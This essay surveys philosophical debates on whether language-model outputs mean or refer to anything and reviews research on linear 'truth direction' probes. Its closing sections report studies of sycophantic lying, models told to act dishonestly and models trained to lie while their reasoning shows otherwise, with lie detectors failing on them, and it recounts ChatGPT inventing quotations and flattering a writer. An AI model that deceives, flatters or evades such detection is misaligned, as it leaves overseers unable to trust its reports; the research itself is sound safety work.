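People do learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. The ant hasn't said anything, but Sita would automatically read the trail as English. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning* and think that people give chatbot output the same kind of meaning.

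Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Strictly, "bat" means nothing here. But the user can choose the reading that answers her question and is most likely to teach her something. She takes "bat" to mean the animal and learns that some mammals can fly.

The ant comparison doesn't explain why chatbots are right so often. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to give a correct answer, nobody would expect the ant to get the next question right. A chatbot can answer thousands of questions correctly when its output is read as English, and the reader's pretence doesn't explain that. One explanation is that the output inherits meaning from the human text behind it, as a photocopy does from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning because the machine preserves what the author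 wrote, whereas a model produces new combinations of words. Still, something about the human text must explain why so many of the answers are correct.

### The categorical analysis

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models "circumvent" the grounding problem by using text written by people who had already connected words to the world. It presents the argument as a diagram from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. In the diagram, the objects are sets, and an arrow can link one item to several others, which allows for ambiguous questions and random outputs.

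The diagram starts with a person who has a question and ends with a set of propositions, or claims about how the world might be. On the human route, she consults books and websites and interprets what she finds. On the model route, she writes a prompt, which enters the model as tokens, and then interprets the string the model produces. Another line of arrows shows how developers turn human writing into tokens, then a dataset, then a trained model.

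Another arrow, representing experience, runs directly from the person to the world, as when she sees that snow is white. The model route has no such arrow, and it reaches propositions only at the last step, which the user carries out. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France.

They also define when the model's answer to a question h is sound:

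$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

An answer from a model is sound if every proposition the user gets from it is one that a well-informed person could have got from human sources. If a user asks what plants need for photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, because it omits water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" isn't sound, because the sources don't support the claim that photosynthesis needs soil. A refusal to answer is sound, since it adds no propositions. Soundness differs from truth because the sources can be wrong, and because a correct answer can go beyond them. For example, a customer service chatbot might write working computer code when its company documents don't cover programming.

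The mathematics makes this definition precise, but it doesn't prove that models fail to refer. Floridi and colleagues leave out the experience arrow because they already think that models have no experience of the world. But the human route doesn't use that arrow either, since the person in Brazil with the atlas reaches propositions about Paris without ever seeing the city. Floridi and colleagues accept that testimony and membership of a community can connect a writer to Paris. They deny that these can do the same for a model, because people also have bodily experience to build on and can answer for what they claim. Externalists, who hold that a word's reference depends on its history and community, would ask why reference requires bodily experience or accountability.

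### Whether output can be both meaningless and bullshit

A meaningless string is neither true nor false, so nobody can be careless about its truth. Anyone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion must therefore reject both the Glasgow account of bullshit and Fisher's as literal descriptions of what models do. They must also reject the claim that models state falsehoods.

Stone and Stojnić use this conflict to argue that the output does have meaning. They discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which ChatGPT claimed to have read her essays and quoted lines that weren't in them. To call those claims false, a critic has to treat them as claims. Even the complaint that the chatbot was flattering her depends on what its words meant. Stone and Stojnić therefore identify three propositions that can't all be true:

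- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first, while Stone and Stojnić give up the second.

The complaints about Guinzburg's chatbot don't settle which to reject, because a critic can rephrase them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". They can therefore say that ChatGPT's output was false as any English speaker would read it, without saying that the output made a claim. Floridi and colleagues can do the same, since they evaluate the propositions that a user gets from the output. Critics could also keep the charge of bullshit by making it against the companies, but it would no longer describe the model's own speech.

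A critic could also argue that a model's output is either meaningless or, if it does mean something, produced without regard for truth. This position is consistent, but each half needs its own support. An invented quotation may be evidence of carelessness, but it isn't evidence that the words lack meaning. A perfect record of accuracy, when the words are read in the natural way, wouldn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument either.

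### Models that take in images or act

Many current systems also process images, run programs or control robots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Harnad's requirement as a connection to something outside language, such as perception or interaction with the physical or social world. Harnad himself holds that a machine that matched people both in using language and in dealing with objects would be grounded.

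Bender and Koller's argument is weaker here too, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They accept that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. They also argued that a model couldn't learn what Java programs do from the code alone. When colleagues pointed out that public code includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs, Bender and Koller agreed that these tests could provide partial grounding if developers equipped the model to interpret them. Reinforcement learning that runs a model's code against tests seems to provide similar grounding.

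Training on images also affects the argument about English*. If a community swapped the meanings of "horse" and "zebra", its captions would pair the two words with different pictures, and a model trained on those captioned pictures would learn different associations. Its output would then depend on at least part of what the words mean. This dependence doesn't give the model an intention to communicate, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that its output has literal meaning.

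Floridi and colleagues think that images and tools change very little, because a digital photograph is another representation and a search result or program output is more content for the model to process. They discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a matching scene improved a model's prediction of the corresponding word by more than word co-occurrence alone would explain. Disabling some of the parts of the model that carried information from the scene made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only linked one set of representations to another.

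This reply seems too strong. A person's brain also receives signals from the eyes rather than the objects themselves. A live camera image of a departure board changes when the platform changes, without anyone describing the board. Floridi and colleagues say that machines lack the experience that people have when they see, but that is a different objection from saying that machines have access only to human descriptions. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether richer contact with the world could eventually amount to grounding.

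The type of tool also matters. A web search usually returns more human writing, while a thermometer reading or the result of a robot's attempt to lift a cup depends directly on the physical world. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose testing such connections separately instead of asking whether a system is grounded or not. The tests would include whether the system interprets single words and new combinations correctly, and whether the interpretation comes from the system or from the person testing it. In a simple grid world, their test agent interpreted individual words accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld. Such an agent might know what "red" and "mug" refer to and still get "red mug" wrong. A system could also pass the tests for reference to objects and fail those for social uses of language. Even passing every test may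 not show what the words mean to the system, because the auditor chooses the correct meanings in advance.

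## The argument that a model's words do refer

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. A child who knows only that quinine is something in tonic water can ask whether it is poisonous, and her question is about quinine. Externalists explain this by looking outside the speaker's head, to the word's history and the community that uses it. If they are right, a language model's lack of contact with the world may not stop its words from referring.

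### How names and nouns get their reference

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam described cases where this theory gives the wrong answer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) explains these cases for AI researchers and applies them to models.

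Their main example, similar to one of Kripke's, is a logic student called Luke. He has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts this news to a friend, but Kurt Gödel proved it. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and Luke's message would be true. But the message is plainly a false claim about Peano.

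Kripke argues that people first attach a name to someone, in a kind of baptism, and then pass it on. Luke got "Peano" from a writer, who got it from earlier writers, and the chain leads back to Peano. Real histories are messier, but the outline explains how a name can refer to someone the speaker is entirely wrong about.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches.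 Part of his explanation is that she defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

### From Luke to language models

Suppose developers train a model on the sentence that Luke read, and it outputs that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Its "Peano" might refer to Peano, as Luke's does, or it might refer to nothing, like the same letters in an ant's trail across the sand. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's word differs from the ant's trail because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because he has hardly any. The model also got the name from that community's writing.

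If so, the argument that models have access only to form is much weaker. The shape of a word doesn't determine what it refers to, but the training text consists of words that people have already used to refer. According to externalists, that history can fix what a word refers to even if the word's user has no way to discover it. For example, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though he is wrong about the name's history.

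Bender and Koller asked whether a system trained on text could learn the connection between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words have that connection. Both sides could be right, since the octopus on the telegraph cable might send messages about coconuts without learning what a coconut is.

They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into replies. Izzy learns to use it well, and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he can refer to Peano, although he has never seen or touched anything outside the chamber. But Izzy is a person, and readers will assume that he really wants to get out. The example is good evidence that isolation needn't prevent reference, but it doesn't show that a speaker can refer without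 a mind.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of a speech community. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", models should do well, since they learn relations between words. Membership might instead require intending to use words as others do, and it is harder to say whether a model could meet that requirement.

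### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke himself held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark hasn't borrowed its reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can be ignorant of what fixes a word's reference, but they object that getting the word from a community isn't enough to borrow its reference, because the aardvark's owner did that too.

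Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection. They argue that a speaker need not intend the word to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, since Luke's case refutes that requirement. Nor must she think explicitly about reference or speech communities, since small children refer without doing so. The most plausible requirement left is an implicit intention to go along with the community's use. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

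Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but they argue that it involves concepts. When a student reads about Peano, she acquires a concept of him, which combines with her other concepts and leads her to use his name. If she later named an aardvark Peano, a second concept would have to explain her use of the name for the animal. They argue that a model has neither kind of concept.

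They also think a speaker needs specific intentions to refer to one of several people who share a name. They use this point against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* that AI systems can refer without attitudes. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote whatever was the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. But millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source for the name, then on this view a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

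This is a good objection to any rule that permanently gives each name a single referent. It is weaker against Mandelkern and Linzen, who could say that the conversation determines which chain of use the chatbot is continuing. The chatbot presumably got the customer's name from his own message or from the bank's records.

The aardvark example also proves less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye need. The owner fails to refer to the emperor because he has a new plan for the name, and it doesn't follow that someone with no plan would fail. Still, exposure to a word can't be enough, and how the speaker uses it must matter too. A parrot that picks up "Napoleon" from its owner got the word from a speech community, but few people would say that the parrot has mentioned the emperor.

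Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement is fairly modest. The model needs an internal state that corresponds to Peano, stays separate from the state for the aardvark, and causes the appropriate uses of the name. A current chatbot can discuss an aardvark called Napoleon and the emperor in the same conversation without confusing them. Experiments on models' internal activity are needed to find out whether internal states of the right kind produce this behaviour, and the fact that models process tokens doesn't settle the question.

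### Bibliotechnism

Perhaps a model needs no intentions of its own for its words to refer, because the people who wrote its training text had them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea, which they call *bibliotechnism*, from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. A library passes on what people have written, and nobody supposes that it has beliefs.

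They distinguish basic meaning from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet in the basic way, which requires her to have beliefs, desires and intentions. The same word in a printed copy of her book refers derivatively, because of its causal connection to what she wrote. Even if a page falls out of the book and lands in a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident with nobody supervising, the word on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

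Models often produce new sentences, so copying can't fully explain why their output has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald argue that each word inherits its meaning from the training text, and that a sentence also needs something to bind its words together. A program that picked words at random from a library would output words that refer. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string would be a fluke with no meaning as a whole. Another program might take that sentence from a book and replace the name. Its output, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", would be new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of a sentence somebody wrote.

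Lederman and Mahowald suggest that intelligibility binds the words together. Grammar alone can't, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. The output seems to be intelligible because the training text was, and Lederman and Mahowald think this is enough to give whole sentences derivative meaning.

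Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that any string is intelligible in some possible language, so intelligibility provides only the ersatz meaning that readers supply. This reply would be strong against an account that relied on intelligibility alone, but Lederman and Mahowald also hold that the individual words already have meanings from the original text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model's output is not sensitive to intelligibility, because training on English*, which has the same text as English but different meanings, would produce the same model. But by that reasoning, a photocopier's output is not sensitive to intelligibility either. It would make the same marks from a page of English* as from an identical page of English, and both copies would keep the meanings of their originals. Lederman and Mahowald point out that what matters is whether the process reliably preserves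 the right features, even if the machine responds only to ink.

A harder question is how much a text can be rearranged before it loses its derivative meaning. Replacing one name in a sentence is a small change, but a page of new argument from a current model may have no recognisable original. The account of intelligibility is too imprecise to determine exactly what has carried over.

### Names for new things

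Lederman and Mahowald raise another difficulty for bibliotechnism, the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody in the training text had ever called him that, so the name had no earlier use to inherit its reference from.

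In a second version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. The picture doesn't exist until the model produces it. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this to see what would follow, and didn't test how reliably they could. Current coding assistants do something similar when they write a new function, name it, and use the name later in the program.

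To explain these cases, a bibliotechnist has to find some human intention that gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four people who might supply it:

- *The rater*, whose preferences shape the model during RLHF. But they expect that models without this training could coin names too.
- *The developer*, who might intend the model's words to refer, much as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred.
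- *The user*, who asked for the name. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
- *The reader*, who understands the name. They find this the most promising option, but a reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had happened to write in the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They appeal to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and predicts more. They argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have intentions. If models do have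 intentions, the second premise of the argument for meaninglessness is false, and models might also have the intentions that Kripke thought borrowing requires.

The Marion Starlight example is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 may never have tied the name to one person. It also credited her with a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, which sounds more like the work of Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, than that of Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day as him. If the name was never tied to one person, it refers either to nobody in particular or to whoever best fits the description, and the words of that description could have inherited their meanings in the ordinary way. The picture and the computer function are more of a problem for bibliotechnism, because in those cases the name has to match a definite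 new thing.

### The vector grounding problem

Mollo and Millière approach reference through theories of how brain states can be about things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they separate five relations that researchers call grounding:

- *Referential grounding* connects a word or internal state to something in the world, as "Paris" connects to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to perception and action, as "football" connects to the sight of a pitch or the movement of a kick.
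- *Relational grounding* connects words to one another, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers achieve when they make sure that they understand each other.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to stored information, such as the rules in a program for diagnosing infections.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Linking the word "football" to an image of a football doesn't explain how the image came to be about footballs. They therefore reject Harnad's solution, which started from the senses, and doubt that adding images to a model is enough. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they think it may lack referential grounding even though it processes photographs.

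Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

1. *Information:* the state carries information about the thing through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. *Function:* the state has the job of carrying that information, because selection or learning preserved it for doing so.

Edge detectors in the brain meet both conditions. These are nerve cells that respond to edges in what an animal sees, and evolution preserved them because they do. In some optical illusions they respond when there is no edge, and this counts as an error because their function is to detect edges. Smoke has no such function, so it can't be in error. Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected to Cappelen and Dever that causes have effects everywhere and most effects don't represent anything. The function condition also deals with this objection.

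Models trained on text meet the information condition indirectly. For example, Paris affected the people who wrote about it, and their writing shaped the model. Mollo and Millière point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium have an equally indirect source. The function condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text correctly, even when the text is false.

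They think training on human preferences provides the clearest case. If raters judge answers only by factual accuracy, internal states that carry information about the world will survive training because they help the model give accurate answers, so they acquire the function of carrying that information. The same reasoning seems to apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the check concerns a fact about the world, such as a country's capital.

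Pretraining might also give internal states such functions, though Mollo and Millière claim this only for limited domains. When text describes something with strict rules, tracking it can be the most efficient way to predict the text. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in records of Othello games. It developed internal states that tracked the board and affected its predictions. General conversation has far fewer strict rules.

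The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's words are about anything. Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are about something doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, since even quite simple animals have internal states that represent things. Lederman and Mahowald similarly object that models without RLHF produce text that seems just as meaningful. But text might seem meaningful simply because readers know the language.

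A more serious problem is that raters reward answers they believe, so training might preserve an internal state because it tracks what raters think about Paris rather than Paris itself. Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided in a scientific theory. But the difference matters on subjects that raters often get wrong. If a state's function is to track raters' opinions, it works properly when it leads the model to repeat a common mistake.

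Their theory also makes reference depend entirely on a model's past. If an untrained network had, by chance, the same internal numbers as a trained chatbot, it would give the same answers. But Mollo and Millière accept that its words wouldn't refer to anything, at least until some training gave its states a function.

### Meaning from relations among words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered Bender and Koller in 2022 with what philosophers call a *conceptual-role* account, which does not appeal to causal history. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise their view, meaning consists of relations among concepts. Models represent many of these relations, including similarities and inferences, so they can use words meaningfully without perceiving what the words stand for.

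The theory works best for logical words. The role of "and", which logicians often write as ∧, consists of three inferences:

$$\frac{A \quad B}{A \wedge B} \qquad \frac{A \wedge B}{A} \qquad \frac{A \wedge B}{B}$$

Someone who accepts "Paris is in France" and "Lyon is in France" may infer "Paris is in France and Lyon is in France", and may infer either part from the combined claim. On a conceptual-role account, anything disposed to use "and" in this way means *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". They conclude that "and" has its usual meaning only if it joins strings that already express claims, and they deny that a model's strings do. The objection therefore depends on their main argument, and won't persuade anyone who thinks that the strings have inherited meanings.

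Words like "water" are a bigger problem, because people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences from the word but refer to different liquids. Mollo and Millière conclude that conceptual roles are enough only for a small group of words, such as logical words, that don't stand for particular things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill may accept this limit, since they titled their paper *Meaning without reference in large language models*, but their account leaves open whether a model's words refer.

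In June 2026 the physicist Joo Yull Rhee tried to combine relations among words with causal history. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that words refer through *referential profiles*. A profile is the organised set of ways people use an expression to identify something, tell it apart from other things, correct mistakes about it and draw conclusions. The profile of "Paris" includes the facts that Paris is France's capital, contains the Louvre and is a different place from Paris, Texas. Two people can use different parts of the profile and still talk about the same city.

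Rhee thinks that a model could inherit such a profile from people's writing about the city. When the model later processes the word "Paris", the surrounding words change its vector, so a sentence about the Louvre activates a different part of the profile from a sentence about Texas. The model then scores each possible next token v:

$$z_v = \langle h, e_v \rangle + b_v$$

Here h is the vector the model computed from the text so far, eᵥ is a vector for the candidate token, and bᵥ is a fixed adjustment. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when the two vectors align. A higher score makes the token more probable. Rhee suggests that many hallucinations occur when the wrong profile becomes active and the model continues fluently from there.

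This helps with the many people called Muhammad, because the context can select one profile among several that share a name. But a profile can't fix reference by itself. Luke's profile for "Peano" is little more than one belief that is false of Peano but true of Gödel, and he still refers to Peano. Rhee doesn't reject the causal history, and claims only that models may have a form of reference derived from human use.

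### False and careless sentences that refer

Even if externalists are right that a model's words refer, Luke's message is still false. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may be totally incompetent on a subject and still refer to things in it. Lederman and Mahowald count the false sentence "Shakespeare was born in 2023" as perfectly intelligible. Mollo and Millière hold that a state counts as a representation partly because it can be wrong.

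Reference doesn't make a model concerned with truth either, and if anything it makes the charge of bullshit easier to support. If "Peano" refers to Peano, then a model that repeats Luke's sentence has produced a falsehood about him. If nothing in the model's training or operation made its output depend on who proved the theorem, then it also produced that falsehood without regard for the truth.

Words can refer even when the machine that produced them doesn't, as an accidental photocopy of the biography shows. Some of a model's words may refer while others in the same sentence don't. For example, a made-up citation can name a real author and a real journal, but an article that nobody wrote. The reader can't tell from the citation alone which parts refer to something real.

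## Whether models represent truth internally

In *Scientific American*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote that there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation. Researchers can test this because they can record every number an openly available model computes. Since 2022, many have searched those numbers for a difference between true and false statements. They have found one, at least for simple facts, but they disagree about what it represents and whether the model uses it.

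### Linear probes

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer it computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token. The vector for the last token can carry information about the whole sentence, so researchers usually record that one. They collect vectors for many statements that they already know to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell the two groups apart:

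$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here h is the recorded vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results, and adds b. The function σ then converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training changes w and b but not the language model. Researchers call w a *truth direction* because moving h in that direction makes the probe rate the statement as more likely to be true.

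Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "The capital of France is Paris" produces h = (2, 1), the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the probe's probability that the sentence is true is about 0.88. If "The capital of France is Lyon" produces h = (0.5, 1), the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and the probability is about 0.27, so the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

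However, the probe would do just as well if the first number measured only how often a city's name appears near the words "capital of France". "The capital of France is not Paris" might then produce h = (2, 1.2), almost the same vector as the sentence without "not". The total would be 1.8, and the probe would give this false sentence a 0.86 probability of being true.

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score near 0 means the probe almost always rates false statements above true ones.

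### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal states that separated a statement from its negation, since only one of the two can be true. Their method didn't use labels saying which statements were true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Later that year Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that linear probes were enough for many kinds of simple statement, and that altering a model's internal states along a truth direction affected its true-or-false answers.

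In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the methods of Burns and of Azaria and Mitchell failed in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Accuracy stayed low even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something other than truth that matched it in the original statements.

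Later studies explain much of this failure. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to affirmative sentences in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost completely reversed true and false. A direction based on both kinds of sentence scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, such a probe handled both affirmative and negated sentences. The early layers seem to represent whether a sentence contains "not", and the model seems to combine this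 with the fact only in later layers. So a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, and a high score in an early layer may have little to do with truth.

### How predicting text could reward tracking truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to reproduce, for example, and people still track the truth about many things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore reject some critics' inference that nothing inside a model tracks the facts, since the pretraining loss contains no term for them.

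In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues describe how a network that only predicts text could come to represent truth internally. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

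They tested this in an artificial world where every text has four parts, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that ignores whether the first answer was correct must give the same prediction for the second answer every time. A network that registers it can give the correct second answer a high probability after a correct first one, and spread its probability widely after a wrong one. If there are very many possible answers, the average loss on the second answer falls by

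$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

If 80 percent of the texts are correct, the saving is about 0.50. It is largest, about 0.69, when half are correct, and falls to about 0.06 when 99 percent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer network on texts that were 99 percent correct. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples. A linear probe started to separate correct texts from incorrect ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the network began to give lower probability to the memorised answer in incorrect texts.

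The layer combines the vectors for the subject and the answer. If the answer matches the one the network has memorised, parts of the two vectors cancel out and the combined vector is shorter. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies whatever remains of a short one, including the prediction for the next answer. A correct pair therefore makes the next prediction sharper. It also differs from incorrect pairs in a way that a linear probe can detect, even though the training data had no labels showing which texts were correct.

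Large models behave in some of the ways this account predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama3-8B sentences about which languages people speak, and found that the right answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's internal states towards the average for true sentences made the right answer more probable again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary writing is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used labels for about 71,000 events mentioned in 2,913 news articles, and found that two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a dam did not burst would count as false. Articles about things that didn't happen might produce the clustering without containing any false statements.

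The word "truth" is also a problem here, because in the artificial world the true answer for a subject is simply the one that appears most often with it. If most of the texts had said that France's capital was Lyon, the network would have learned to treat "Paris" as the error. The experiment shows how predicting text can reward a network for separating usual claims from unusual ones. This separates true claims from false ones only to the extent that writers usually get things right.

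### Where truth directions stop working

If a model had a single internal mark for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

- *Definitional*, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- *Empirical*, such as the temperature at which water boils at sea level.
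- *Logical*, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- *Fictional*, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- *Ethical*, in which a person describes doing something that most people would consider right or wrong.

Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and also worked well on the other four kinds. This would be hard to explain if each probe had learned only a quirk of its training sentences. But the probes weren't simply detecting facts about the real world, because they also worked on fictional statements, such as those about Frodo, which are "true" only according to a book.

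The same probes scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, in which a model gives a user the answer he wants instead of the one it would otherwise give. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and said which answer he believed. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

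A model that switches its answer may have changed its belief rather than lied, just as a student may change her mind when a mathematician disagrees with her. A probe that found no lie would then be right. The experiment assumes that the model still believes its first answer after the switch, and the probe's failure to detect a lie could mean that this assumption is wrong.

In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user now expected falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies. The probes again scored close to chance. A probe that responded only to whether the statements were true should have ranked them backwards, with a score near 0. So the instruction seems to have disturbed the signal the probes relied on.

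A probe trained on every kind of statement and lie together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some directions that work across many subjects and some that work for only one, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. This would explain why earlier researchers found both broad success and total failure. But Ying and colleagues found the general direction by training on every kind of case they had, and they warn that it may still miss new kinds of deception.

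In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to deal with the uncertainty about what a model believes by training 13 models to make false statements while their written reasoning showed that they held the opposite view. When 31 other models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, were prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On Cooney's 13 models, every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning stayed fairly accurate, at 82 percent, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to select the models. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

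Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to check a statement. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements that count cities in a list, such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", and the problems began with lists of three. Training on harder examples hardly helped. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on similar lists, so the model did partly represent whether these statements were true, but along a different direction.

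Similarly, probes on the later layers could separate correct sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, from incorrect ones, but they did poorly when the calculation had two or three steps. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a plain factual statement also turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original one.

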